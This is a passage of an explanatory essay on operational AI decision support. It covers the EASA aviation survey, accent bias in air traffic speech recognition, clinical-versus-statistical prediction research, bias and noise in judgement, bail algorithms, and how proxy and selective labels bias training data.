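# Consistent algorithms and human contextual judgement in operational AI decision support

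## What operational decision support does and what people fear from it

A decision support system is software that predicts, ranks or recommends while a person keeps formal authority over the decision. Operational systems advise people who run things day to day, such as airport staff who plan gates, ships' officers who decide when to turn, maintenance engineers and welfare caseworkers. These systems are attractive because the same inputs produce the same answer on every shift. The people who work with them have two worries. One is that the software repeats the unfairness and mistakes in the records it learned from. The other is that it is too objective, because it leaves out commercial promises, local hazards and other things a sensible person would weigh.

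### The airport gate case

Both worries appear in a survey of aviation professionals by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). One of its cases, described in Berlenga's *Ethics for AI in Aviation* (2025), puts the respondent in the role of a terminal manager. The airport's planners have been assigning gates by scheduled landing time, without considering how far connecting passengers must walk, and passengers miss flights and complain. The airport then trains a system to propose gates that shorten the walk and to allocate direct-access gates and bus gates fairly. A domestic airline with a large fleet at the airport has its own traffic pattern, which may influence the system's behaviour through the airport's training data. The developers have tried to remove bias, but some airlines may still get better gates than others that pay the same fees. The scenario treats this residual risk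 as acceptable.

EASA ran the survey for three weeks, ending in January 2024, and publicised it through its own AI community and digital channels. Anyone who worked in aviation and had some link to AI could answer. The 231 valid respondents read eight hypothetical cases and rated each on three seven-point scales: comfort (feeling relaxed about the situation), trust (believing that something is safe and reliable) and acceptance (being able to agree to it).

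The gate case was the best received of the eight. Its mean comfort score of 5.17 was the highest in the survey, even though the question explicitly mentioned "potentially biased outcomes". Trust that the system would treat airlines fairly was lower, at 4.67, and acceptance was 4.82. Of the 203 people who answered the acceptance question, 58.6% leaned towards accepting and 24.1% towards refusing. Of all respondents, 80.5% wanted regulation of market fairness where AI is used. Berlenga notes that the case has no direct link to aviation safety, which is probably why so many people accepted a known risk of bias.

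However, the acceptance question asked about letting the system take over gate allocation with no human intervention to change its decision. EASA's (2026) scale for AI in aviation puts support for a person who decides at Level 1, and operation with little or no human intervention in real time at Level 3. So the 24.1% refused something well beyond decision support, and at least one of them wrote that they would prefer a system that makes suggestions and leaves the final decision to qualified staff.

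The 24.1% were 49 people. EASA asked them what would change their minds, and Berlenga sorted the answers into 211 points. Nearly half (99) concerned the system, chiefly its performance and the need for human oversight. Another 63 concerned unfair bias. Respondents wanted someone to monitor and correct it, or wanted rules against it in the design. One proposed a fairness setting that staff could adjust, and another proposed lower fees for the airlines that lose out. A further 36 concerned the market, including ten that expressed fear of commercial manipulation and corruption, and ten about the economic effect on operators. The remaining 13 called for regulation. One respondent objected to the manager's position, in which "unfairness of the planning is known but I am responsible for fair planning".

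Across all eight cases, the mean was 4.4 on a scale from 1 to 7, so the average respondent was close to neutral. Berlenga reads the mean as mildly positive, but against a midpoint of 3.5 rather than the correct 4. Still, 171 of the 231 respondents (74%) refused at least one case. The lowest score, 3.62, was for a scenario where a cyberattack forces air traffic controllers to take over manually from a system that has done the work for years.

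The survey establishes that experienced people have these worries, and what the worries are. For that purpose, the reasons given by respondents who refused are more useful than the average scores. The survey doesn't measure how often real gate systems favour an airline, because EASA wrote the bias into the scenario. Nor does it show what a manager would do at work, since a certification engineer who imagines running a terminal doesn't have to deal with an angry airline the next day. The respondents were also self-selected. 76% worked directly with AI systems and 78% counted as senior, so they may be more comfortable with the technology than the average gate planner, or more alert to its faults. Their answers date from January 2024, and AI has changed a great deal since then.

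### When the system mishears some voices

Another of EASA's cases shows bias from training data more plainly. Software monitors the radio traffic between controllers and pilots and, when it detects a misunderstanding, requires both to confirm the instruction. It misinterprets some voices more often than others, such as those of non-native English speakers, so one controller may be interrupted regularly while a colleague goes weeks without an interruption.

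| Result | Gate allocation | Speech monitoring | All eight cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort (mean, 1–7) | 5.17 | 4.89 | 4.58 |
| Trust (mean, 1–7) | 4.67 | 4.11 | 4.28 |
| Acceptance (mean, 1–7) | 4.82 | 4.30 | 4.34 |
| Leaning towards refusal | 24.1% | 28.6% | – |
| Wanting regulation | 80.5% | 87.9% | – |

The trust rows are not directly comparable, because the speech question was about data privacy and the gate question was about fairness. The acceptance question for speech did mention the unequal performance, and 26% of those who answered had no opinion.

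In EASA's scenario, the developers trained the system on a representative set of recordings, but that does not rule out the problem. A representative sample of mostly European voices contains few Asian ones, so a model can do badly on Asian voices and still have a low average error.

Real systems show gaps of this sort. *Adapting Automatic Speech Recognition for Accented Air Traffic Control Communications* (Wee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of the same small speech model, Whisper, and found that each did better than the other on the kind of recordings it was trained on. The measure was word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. The version trained on ATCO2, a public collection of controller recordings with few strong accents, had an error rate of 43% on that collection and 70% on controllers with Southeast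 Asian accents. The version that Wee and colleagues trained on 37 hours of Southeast Asian recordings had an error rate of 10% on those accents and 57% on ATCO2.

Accent is only part of the difference, since the recordings also vary in place names, phrasing and radio noise. *ASTRA* (2026), which describes a training simulator for controllers, reports that the large Whisper model, before any special training, had an error rate of 24% on everyday Singaporean-accented speech, but about 79% on Singaporean controllers and 80% on mostly Western ones. For that model, the radio and the jargon evidently mattered far more than the accent. After training on a mixture of both kinds of controller speech, the ASTRA system had error rates between 20% and 35% on both.

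### From data to decision

Most decision support systems go through the same steps, and trouble can enter at each of them.

Decision support starts with records of the past, such as an airport's logs of flights, gates, delays and planners' choices. *Bias* is error that leans in one direction, either on average or against a particular group or party. If planners spent years giving the home airline the near gates, a model that learns to imitate them will do the same. *Noise* is unwanted variation between judgements of the same case, by different people or by one person at different times, as when two planners pick different gates for the same late arrival. Researchers' measurements of noise are a large part of the argument for algorithms. Training a model on thousands of choices averages away much of the noise, but not a bias that the planners shared.

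Developers must also decide which recorded quantity the model should learn to predict. Often the thing they care about is not in the records, so they use a *proxy label*, a recorded quantity that stands in for it. If an airport measures inconvenience by complaints, its model will learn mainly about the passengers who complain. A related problem is *selective labels*, where outcomes are known only for some cases because earlier decisions determined which ones could be observed. A welfare office finds out whether a claim was fraudulent only if a caseworker chose to investigate it.

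The next choice is the *objective function*, the quantity the system is built to maximise or minimise, such as total walking time. This choice can favour an airline even when the data are free of errors, because the largest savings in walking come from the airline with the most connecting passengers. Meyer (2024) makes the general point that people take decisions at many stages of building and deploying such systems, so using an algorithm does not remove human biases and limitations. They move to an earlier stage, where the gate planner does not see them.

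*Consistency* means that the finished model gives the same recommendation for cases that are the same in every respect relevant to the decision. Two flights with equal loads, equal connections and the same free gates get equal treatment whoever is on duty. A consistent recommendation can still be wrong, and is most likely to be wrong in an *out-of-distribution case*, one unlike those on which the system was trained. Marine Link, a trade publication, relays an account of a congestion tool that was calibrated on European ports and tried at the port of Mombasa in 2022. The tool kept underestimating how long trucks would take because it had no variables for informal queues at the gate or delays at the border. The account is second-hand, but the mechanism is easy to believe, and the tool presumably made the same errors whenever the same conditions recurred.

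A person then makes the final decision. *Contextual judgement* is that person's use of facts, purposes or relationships in the case that the system's inputs and objective leave out, as when a manager honours a promise to an airline whose passengers had the long walk all last week. *Private information* is narrower and covers only relevant facts that the person has and the algorithm does not, such as learning by phone that a boarding bridge is jammed. An *override* is a decision to depart from the recommendation, such as sending the flight to gate 12 when the system recommended gate 4. *Override precision* is the share of overrides made in cases where the system was wrong. If a manager overrides the system twenty times in a month and the system was wrong in twelve of those cases, the manager's override precision is 60%.

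Overrides are easiest to defend in *broken-leg cases*, where one rare, decisive fact outside the model makes its prediction plainly wrong. The name comes from an example in which a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg. *Automation bias*, by contrast, is the tendency to accept a system's advice without weighing other available evidence, as when a ship's officer follows a suggested turn without looking out of the window. The EU's AI Act, in a passage reproduced in Waller's *The ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, calls for the people who oversee high-risk systems to stay aware of this tendency. Practitioners in *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) go further and describe deference to an algorithm's authority as a source of bias, whatever the state of the data. EASA likewise warns that simply putting a human "in the loop" is not enough.

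### Three positions

Professionals outside the airport have a similar mix of hopes and fears. In *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, Jirak and colleagues (2026) showed seafarers and nautical students still images of two encounters between ships, along with an assistant's advice on avoiding a collision. Of the 166 people who opened the survey, 66 finished it, about half of them captains or officers of the watch. They liked the idea of getting a second opinion and saving time, which one respondent would use to consider external factors that the assistant might not have data on. They also feared that officers would stop thinking for themselves, that juniors would never learn to judge traffic, and that a failed sensor or jammed GPS signal would lead to wrong advice. A small survey using still images cannot show how officers behave on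 a real bridge, but Zoubir et al. (2025) found a compatible preference in *Autonomy aweigh*. In their simulator and online studies, 68 experienced seafarers wanted software to gather and analyse information and people to decide on the route.

Pilots in *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) talked mostly about the bias that a system might induce in them, though four added that AI does not overlook things under time pressure. One pilot thought that having the system consider "soft factors" as well would be a bit like taking the decision away. People's views of algorithms also depend on the kind of task. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) cites a 2018 American experiment in which people judged algorithms and human managers about equally fair for mechanical tasks such as scheduling. They associated the algorithms with efficiency and objectivity, and valued the managers for their authority and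 the recognition they could give.

The argument about operational decision support comes down to three positions.

Much human error comes from judging similar cases differently for no reason, and a system that treats them the same way removes that error. Anyone who wants to depart from the system's advice should have to show that such departures improve results.

*Biased data make consistency harmful.* A system that has learned from biased records applies that bias to every case, whereas planners with differing judgements would have let some cases escape it. Because the output looks neutral, the harm is harder to notice and challenge.

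*Some decisions need more than objectivity.* Even with clean data and correct calculations, some decisions depend on promises, relationships or hazards that no objective function contains. A person who knows the case and answers for the outcome should therefore be free to depart from the system's recommendation.

These positions call for conflicting remedies. If the problem is biased data, the airport should correct the records and the objective, then require staff to follow the system's recommendations, since a manager who can overrule them can bring back the old favouritism. If the problem is missing context, the airport should let the manager overrule the system and accept some noise in the decisions.

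## The case for consistent algorithms

The argument for holding staff to a system's recommendations is older than AI. It grew out of studies from the 1920s onwards, in which psychologists and sociologists compared experts' predictions about people with the output of simple formulas and found that the formulas usually did at least as well. The argument can hold even for a simple algorithm, but only if experts' judgements vary for reasons unrelated to the case and this variation does more harm than the formula's omissions.

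### Clinical and statistical prediction

The American psychologist Paul Meehl set out the standard comparison between expert judgement and statistical methods in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. In clinical prediction, an expert forms a judgement from the information about a person. In statistical prediction, a formula or a table of past frequencies turns the information into a forecast, and anyone who applies it gets the same answer.

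The earliest comparison Meehl found concerned parole. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess used the records of men paroled from Illinois prisons to count how many of 21 factors, such as type of crime, age and previous offences, were favourable for each man. Every factor had the same weight. According to Meehl's figures, reproduced in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the count was right 76% of the time when it predicted that a man would keep to his parole, against 85% and 80% for two prison psychiatrists. When it predicted failure, it was right 69% of the time, against 30% and 51%. Unlike the count, the psychiatrists could also set cases aside as doubtful. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, gives different figures for the count (86% and 51%, with a cut-off of ten favourable factors), which would put it level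 with or ahead of both psychiatrists on both kinds of prediction.

In other studies the experts had far more information than the formula used. Theodore Sarbin compared forecasts of first-term grades for 162 students who entered the University of Minnesota in 1939. A clerk put two numbers, high school rank and an aptitude score, into an equation. Counsellors, most of them with doctorates, had the same two numbers plus further test scores, an eight-page form and an interview with the student. For men, the clerk's forecasts had a correlation of .45 with the actual grades, and the counsellors' forecasts had a correlation of .35. (A correlation of 0 means forecasts and outcomes are unrelated, and 1 means they line up perfectly.) For women the figures were .70 and .69. Meehl did not regard the differences as significant, but the extra information evidently did not make the counsellors more accurate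 than the equation.

Meehl counted 16 to 20 relevant studies, depending on how strict the criteria for relevance were. In all but one, the statistical predictions were about as good as the experts' or better. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, later reclassified the exception as a tie because of a statistical error. Meehl was cautious about generalizing from these results because nearly all the studies predicted reoffending, recovery from psychosis or success in training. Some also tested an equation on the same people whose data had set its weights, which makes the equation look more accurate than it would be for new people. And the reports often included little information about how good the experts were.

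Decades later, a larger review, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), collected 136 studies on health and human behaviour in which a person and a formula or other fixed procedure had predicted the same thing. The formula was clearly better in 64 studies, the expert was clearly better in 8, and the other 64 were close to ties. "Clearly better" meant a gap about as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate. In most of the studies the experts had all the formula's information and more, and in none did the formula have more than the expert. Experience and training made little or no difference to how well experts did against the formula. The reviewers had hoped to identify fields where experts do better, but the eight exceptions had nothing obvious in common. A second review, by Ægisdóttir and colleagues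 in 2006, had similar results. Of 48 predictions, 52% favoured the statistical method and 10% favoured the expert.

In nearly half of Grove's studies, the formula and the human judge tied. Grove and Meehl count these ties in the formula's favour because it usually costs less. That is reasonable for a psychologist who spends hours on each patient, but weaker for an airport that has to keep a planner on duty anyway, where a tie gives little reason to require the planner to follow the system. The studies also did not include gate planning or ship handling, so applying their results to operations is an inference. The best support for it is an explanation of why formulas outperform human judgement that does not depend on anything specific to patients or prisoners.

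### Models that beat the judges they copy

*Man versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) provides the most direct evidence that variation within one expert's judgement is part of the problem. Fitting a formula normally requires records of how past cases turned out. Goldberg asked whether a formula fitted only to an expert's own past judgements could improve on that expert.

The test used data that Meehl had collected on 861 psychiatric patients, each with 11 scores from a personality questionnaire, the MMPI. Hospitals had diagnosed every patient as either neurotic or psychotic. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists looked at each patient's scores and rated how likely the patient was to be psychotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg then fitted a linear equation, a weighted sum of the 11 scores that came as close as possible to that psychologist's ratings. He did not use the diagnoses to fit the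 equations.

The typical psychologist's ratings had a correlation of .28 with the diagnoses, and the typical model's had a correlation of .31. The gain was small, but 86% of the models were more accurate than the psychologist they imitated. When Goldberg built the models from only a tenth of the cases and compared them with the psychologists on the rest, 72% of the models were still more accurate.

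Each psychologist had a usual way of weighing the scores but departed from it when tired, bored or distracted. An equation that copies the psychologist's judgements can be more accurate because it applies the usual weights identically to every patient. But it also loses any valid insight that a weighted sum cannot express, so it is more accurate only if the psychologist's inconsistency caused more error than the insight prevented.

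Goldberg's algebra gives a rough check of that trade. The model's correlation with the truth is G × Rₑ, where G measures how closely the psychologist's weighting agrees with the best possible weighting, and Rₑ is the correlation that the best possible weighting would achieve. For the typical psychologist, G was .68 and Rₑ was .46, so the model's correlation was .31. The psychologist's ratings correlated .77 with the model (Rₛ), and multiplying by this figure lowers .31 to .24. Insight that the equation could not express then adds back about .05, which brings the result close to the .28 that Goldberg measured for the psychologist. Departures from the usual weights did contain some knowledge, but it added less accuracy than the inconsistency removed.

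Two limits matter for operational systems. A model keeps any bias that the judges share, as with the gate planners. The comparison also relies on correlation, which does not change when every rating is too high by the same amount, so it cannot detect a constant bias.

### Crude rules

The most obvious explanation for Goldberg's result is that the psychologists had good weights but applied them badly. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) tested this explanation by replacing the judges' weights with random ones. Dawes and a colleague, Bernard Corrigan, put all the factors on a common scale, fixed only the direction of each weight (higher test scores count in an applicant's favour, for example) and drew its size at random, 10,000 times for each data set. They also tried weighting every factor equally.

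| Prediction | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis (Goldberg's data) | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| Grades, as judged by Illinois students | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Grades, as judged by Oregon students | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 |
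| Experimenters' values for ellipses | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 | – |

The figures are average correlations with the true outcome. Random weights did about as well as the models of the judges, and equal weights did better than either in all five data sets. The judges' particular weights therefore contributed very little. Part of the models' gain came from the judges' choice of which factors to include and whether each one should raise or lower the prediction. The rest came from adding up the factors the same way every time.

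The most striking comparison is in the fourth row, between equal weights at .48 and a university admissions committee at .19. It is also the least reliable. The committee had changed its rating scale from year to year, so its figure covers only 23 of the 111 students.

Weights matter so little because different weighted sums of the same factors usually rank cases in much the same order. If two factors are unrelated, a total that counts the first double still has a correlation of .80 with a total that counts the second double. Fitted weights also reflect chance patterns in a small sample, and Dawes estimates that they need 15 or 20 cases per factor before they predict better than equal weights. The results in the table fit that estimate. Fitted weights did clearly better than equal weights on Goldberg's 861 patients and worse on the grades of 90 students. An airport with years of flight logs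 should fit its weights, while a small port with few records might do better with a short checklist and simple addition. *Psychological AI* describes a recent version of the idea, which predicts whether defendants will turn up in court by selecting a few factors, fitting weights to them and then rounding the weights.

An algorithm that gives each factor a fixed weight works only if each factor affects the decision in the same direction regardless of the others. A strong westerly wind favours one direction of a runway and may rule out the opposite one, so no single weight for wind speed could be right for both. Someone who understands the job has to notice this and record the wind relative to the runway.

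Dawes gives experts the role of choosing and describing the evidence, because they do this well but are bad at combining what they find. In a study by Hillel Einhorn, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded a set of features and then rated the overall severity. Their severity ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients survived, but the features they had recorded did predict survival when combined by a regression equation. An older study of electroshock treatment, described by Grove and Meehl, had a similar result. A scale that added up 30 ratings, some as impressionistic as a patient's "anal-erotic" character, correctly identified 90% of the patients who went into remission, while the psychiatric staff's overall judgement identified 52%.

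Dawes knew of one published exception. Robert Libby asked 43 loan officers to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. On average, the officers classified 74% of the firms correctly, and models of the officers classified 72% correctly. When Goldberg rescaled some skewed financial ratios and reanalysed the data, 72% of the models beat the officers they were based on. This reanalysis is open to suspicion, because an analyst who expects models to win may keep adjusting until they do. However, a single ratio, assets to liabilities, classified 80% of the firms correctly, and only a few officers did better.

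### Bias, noise and the size of an error

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein turned these findings into a general case against unexamined judgement in their 2021 book *Noise*. In one example, underwriters at an insurance company set premiums for the same made-up customers. Executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10%, but the median difference was 55%. A practical advantage of studying noise is that a company can measure it by giving several people the same case, without knowing the correct answer.

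To see what noise costs, suppose that staff estimate how many minutes an aircraft will need at the gate. Write each error as b + n, where b is the average error (the bias) and n is the distance of this particular error from the average. The squared error is b² + 2bn + n². Over many judgements n averages zero, because b has already absorbed the average, so the middle term disappears. What remains is b² plus the average of n². The square root of that last average is the standard deviation of the errors, which serves as the measure of noise. Therefore:

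mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Reducing noise helps whatever the bias is. When noise and bias are equal, cutting either by a minute helps by the same amount.

Noise has three parts. *Level noise* is the difference between people's averages, as when one planner always allows more time than another. *Pattern noise* is a person's stable tendency to react differently to particular kinds of case, such as a planner who is generous with wide-body aircraft and tight with small ones. *Occasion noise* is the variation in one person's judgement of the same case, from mood, tiredness or what happened an hour before. If the three are independent, their squares add up:

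noise² = level noise² + pattern noise² + occasion noise²

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein break down the noise in a study in which 208 American federal judges sentenced the same 16 hypothetical offenders. The average sentence was 7 years and the total noise was 3.4 years. Level noise, which comes from some judges being harsher overall than others, was 2.4 years. The other component, also 2.4 years, came from judges being harsh on different offenders. Each judge saw each case once, so the study could not separate stable patterns from occasion noise.

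At the airport, the algorithm has a bias of 6 minutes and no noise, so its mean squared error is 6² = 36. Judgements by whoever is on duty have a bias of 2 minutes and noise of 7 minutes, so their mean squared error is 2² + 7² = 53. The algorithm does better even though its bias is three times as large.

However, if two people each make an estimate and the airport uses the average, the bias stays at 2 but the noise term halves, from 49 to 24.5. The total error is then 2² + 24.5 = 28.5, which is lower than the algorithm's. Averaging people's estimates is thus an alternative to automation, and anyone who cites noise as a reason to automate should explain why a second opinion would not be enough.

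The result depends on several assumptions. Squared error has to be a fair measure of how much errors matter, so that being ten minutes out is a hundred times as bad as being one minute out. The two people must have the same bias and the same amount of noise, and their noise must be independent. If the correlation between their noise is above about 0.3, the algorithm has the lower error again, and colleagues who trained together or talk before answering could easily exceed that. The judgements must also come from two different people. Suppose the noise of 7 consists of level noise of 6, pattern noise of 3 and occasion noise of 2 (36 + 9 + 4 = 49). Asking the same planner twice halves only the occasion part, so the total squared error falls only from 53 to 51.

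In Goldberg's data, the average rating of all 29 psychologists had a correlation of .35 with the diagnoses, compared with .31 for the typical model and .33 for a model of the average itself. Averaging had already removed most of the variation that a model would remove. But it required every psychologist to rate every patient, and it would be impractical for an airport to consult 29 planners about a late arrival. A simple formula that, unlike the models, drew on the diagnoses reached .44 just by adding three of the scores and subtracting two others.

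The example also assumes that the algorithm's bias is the same in every case. Such a bias is the easiest kind to remove, because an airport that discovers it can subtract six minutes from every estimate. When the bias varies from case to case, its contribution to the mean squared error is the average of the squared biases. A perfectly consistent system can still be ten minutes too high for half the flights and ten minutes too low for the other half, which gives it no bias on average but a mean squared error of 100. Some AI systems are also noisy. A language model, for example, can give different answers to the same question.

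### Broken legs

Meehl took seriously the most natural objection to formulas, which is that a person may know a relevant fact that the formula leaves out. In his example, someone has a 90% chance of going to the cinema on a Friday, based on past records, but anyone who knows that this person has a broken leg will rightly put the chance near zero.

The example is convincing because a broken leg is easy to verify, its effect is close to certain, and two observers would draw the same conclusion from it. It is also rare enough that nobody would have put it in the table. A jammed boarding bridge meets the same conditions, but a feeling that tonight's passengers will be slow to disembark does not, although the person on duty may find it just as compelling.

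In a 1989 article in *Science*, Meehl, Dawes and David Faust concluded that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find so many exceptions that their wrong changes outnumber their right ones. If a formula makes 100 yes-or-no forecasts and gets 90 right, only ten changes can help. Someone who changes 20 forecasts and corrects six of the ten errors also spoils 14 correct forecasts. The number of correct forecasts falls from 90 to 82, even though that person can truthfully cite six cases in which their judgement was better than the formula's.

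Dawes gives two reasons why the stories carry so much weight. People remember their successes against the formula, and some judgements bring about their own confirmation. A waiter who decides that a table will tip badly gives it less attention, gets a small tip and feels vindicated. A planner who expects an airline to be late and gives its gate away could cause the delay and feel vindicated too. Dawes recommends writing predictions down before the outcome is known, so that failures are as easy to recall as successes.

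Meehl's own remedy was similar. When an expert says that a case is different, one should check how often the expert has been right when saying so. An expert who makes exceptions and still does worse than the table should follow the table. "Always the actuary will have the final word", Meehl concludes in the book. Experts can still override the table under this rule, but only if they have a record of good overrides.

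Exceptions also affect people whose cases are not being considered. Dawes points out that if a university admits a student with a low score because of a special talent, it must reject a student with a higher score, who may have an equally impressive talent that nobody looked for. Similarly, when the number of near gates is fixed, giving one to an airline that telephones takes it from another airline that may have an equally good reason to need it but didn't call.

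### Is the comparison rigged?

Recht accepts the evidence but argues that it is less surprising than it looks, because statistical rules win almost by definition under the terms of Meehl's comparison. The comparison applies to questions with a small set of possible answers and information that a machine can process, where success is measured by the average over many cases.

The proof starts by sorting the cases into groups with identical records. Any method that relies only on the records must make the same prediction for everyone in a group, because it can't tell them apart. The group's average score then depends only on that prediction and on the share of the group for whom the event happens. The best prediction is therefore a function of that share, which is a statistic.

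A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the probability given and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so lower scores are better. If 30 of 100 passengers with identical records will miss their connections, giving every passenger a 30% chance scores 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21, and any other single probability scores worse. A planner who gives half of them 20% and the other half 40%, with no real basis for the distinction, scores 0.22. The extra 0.01 is the square of the planner's noise, the 0.1 by which each estimate differs from 0.3. Recht uses the term *metrical determinism* for the general phenomenon that the choice of measure determines which procedure is best.

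The best reply is that the proof covers only contests in which neither side has additional information, and most of the actual contests weren't like that. In Sarbin's study, the counsellors had interviewed the students. In most of the studies that Grove and colleagues reviewed, the experts knew things that the formula left out. Under the proof, such an expert could still tell apart two people whose records match, and so beat the best possible rule. Experts had this opportunity for decades and seldom used it, but that is an empirical finding about people and doesn't follow from the scoring. The proof also concerns only the best rule, so it gives no reason to expect that equal or random weights would beat trained professionals.

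Scoring by averages is also harder to avoid than Recht's closing appeal for discretion suggests. An airport that handles hundreds of flights a day will have some procedure for estimating delays, and a procedure with a smaller average error will strand fewer passengers. Planners who reject averages should still explain to passengers why their own method is better.

Even so, the objection applies to much operational work. The case for consistency remains strong for forecasts that recur often and have a recorded outcome, such as how long a flight will occupy a gate or whether a pump will fail this month. It is weaker when people must decide which outcome they want. For example, no later event will show whether the home airline or a newcomer should have had the last near gate. Recht also stresses that past frequencies go out of date, sometimes quickly, so a rule that beat the staff in last year's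 data may not beat them after a new terminal opens. And to a person affected by a decision, its effect on them matters more than the average outcome.

Recht notes that Meehl never proposed getting rid of clinicians and thought their expertise was essential for open-ended questions.

Dawes describes a case in which researchers separated questions of value from questions of fact. In the 1970s the Denver police wanted a new type of bullet, and opponents said it would cause worse injuries. Both sides had ballistics experts and argued about particular bullets. The researchers, Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman, asked the policymakers to name what they cared about (stopping an attacker, serious injury, and danger to bystanders) and had ballistics experts rate each bullet separately on those criteria. The policymakers couldn't agree on the weights, so the researchers proposed equal ones. This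 formula could settle the dispute only because people had first chosen the criteria. The resulting bullet stopped attackers better and was less likely to injure than the one in use, and the city council adopted it.

### Bail decisions

The best-known modern test concerns American judges who decide whether a defendant should wait for trial in jail. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review the research in *Man and Machine*. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) trained a machine learning model to predict whether defendants would fail to appear in court or commit another offence if released. The records have selective labels, meaning that they show what released defendants did but not what jailed defendants would have done. Because courts had assigned cases at random to judges who differed in leniency, the researchers could partly address this problem by using the lenient judges' releases as evidence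 about people whom stricter judges would have jailed.

In simulations, following the model would have cut crime (mainly failures to appear) by up to 24.7% with no more people in jail, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9% with no more crime. Strict judges jailed additional people from across the whole range of predicted risk, rather than those with the next highest risk. The judges also gave too much weight to the current charge, which is a bias rather than noise. As Goldberg had found, a model trained only to imitate the judges' decisions did better than the judges themselves, in this case at reducing crime.

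Later findings are more mixed. Rambachan (2024) reanalysed the same data with weaker assumptions about judges' goals and estimated that at least 20% of judges made systematic prediction errors. Replacing those judges' decisions with an algorithm's where the errors occurred improved results. Whether replacing every decision would help depended on how one weighs jail against crime. Angelova and colleagues (2025) found that a minority of judges outperformed the algorithm when they overrode it.

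A poor algorithm can also do worse than human judgement. Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) examined the Public Safety Assessment, a simple points score that many American courts use, and found that its recommendations were needlessly harsh and less accurate than the judges' decisions. They also analysed the first randomised field trial of such a score, with 1,891 cases. Judges who received the score followed its recommendation 70% of the time, and their error rates did not differ significantly from those in cases without the score. The judges were free to depart from the score, so the trial tested its effect as advice rather than the effect of following it strictly.

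## The case that training data make the system biased

Most of the studies that favour formulas compared predictions with a recorded outcome, such as a student's grades or a parolee's return to crime. Operational records are often less reliable, because the organisation's past decisions determined what went into them. A model can predict such records well and still be wrong about the pumps, flights or people they describe. A consistent system then repeats the error in every similar case.

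### How bias gets into a model

*Proxy labels* are easy to overlook because the model can do exactly what its developers asked. Suppose an airline trains a model on repair costs to find which of its pumps are wearing out. A remote station that is short of mechanics and parts carries out fewer repairs, so it spends little on its pumps and the model ranks them as healthy. The model forecasts costs correctly, but its developers were wrong to treat low spending as a sign of good condition.

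Giving a model more information can make its bias worse. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) uses the example of American courts, which want to know who will commit a crime but have records only of arrests. If two people have the same number of past arrests but one lives in a heavily policed district, that person has probably committed fewer offences, because each offence was more likely to lead to an arrest. But that person is also more likely to be arrested again, so a model that includes the district gives them the higher risk score. The same would happen with two machines that each have three recorded faults, if inspectors visit one every week and the other twice a year.

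Suppose a model is meant to predict a true outcome Y from inputs X but is trained on a proxy Y′. If, among cases with the same X, a higher value of an extra input Z goes with a higher Y′ but a lower Y, or the reverse, the model predicts Y better without Z, at least if its prediction is linear in Z. If the proxy differs from the truth only by random noise, extra inputs help as usual. Nobody can check from the data alone whether Z is related to Y and Y′ in opposite directions, because the records don't contain Y. When Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested this condition on 25,918 felony cases, they had to simulate the true offending, and whether including the district helped depended on what they assumed about that offending. An airline would have to ask people who know how its fault records came about.

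*Selective labels* leave gaps in the data that ordinary testing can't find. If port inspectors looking for undeclared chemicals have always opened containers from the same few shippers, the records contain almost no information about the others. Testing the model on held-back records will still give a good result, because those records have the same gap. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* (2022) gives a medical example, a model of stroke risk in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury were all predictors. These are really signs that a person uses a lot of health care, and someone who often sees doctors is presumably also more likely to have a stroke diagnosed.

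In EASA's speech-monitoring case, the problem was that the recordings contained few examples of some accents. Data can also be plentiful but of poorer quality for one group. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (2024) examines a risk score that relies on family history, which medical records report less completely for Black patients. A blank family history is therefore less informative for a Black patient than for a White one. A model that ignored race treated both blanks the same way and underestimated Black patients' risk. When the model took race into account, Black participants made up 74.4% of the half with the highest predicted risk, compared with 66.1% when it did not. Similarly, an empty fault log is weak evidence that equipment is working well if the station seldom records faults.

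This result goes against the common instinct to hide the group from the model. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi similarly report that, in criminal justice, models that ignore gender can overpredict women's reoffending because they treat women like men with similar records.

Hiding the group also does little about past favouritism. Suppose an airport removes airline names from the records before it trains a model to imitate planners who favoured the home airline. If that airline flies most of the narrow-body aircraft that arrive before seven, the model can learn that early narrow-body flights get near gates, and the airline keeps its advantage even though no rule mentions it. Lawyers would call a comparable effect on a protected group indirect discrimination. *AI Fairness in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a job advertisement that asks for native English speakers,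 which disadvantages other nationalities however well they speak the language. Cleaning the records would help here, although an objective can favour one airline even when the records are perfect.

### Two sites and a hundred inspections

A system's advice can also shape the data it later learns from. Suppose a company has two sites, A and B, each with 100 machines, 10 of which are hazardous at any time. Last year, for reasons now forgotten, managers assigned 80 of 100 inspections to A and 20 to B. Inspectors found 8 hazards at A and 2 at B, leaving 2 undiscovered at A and 8 at B.

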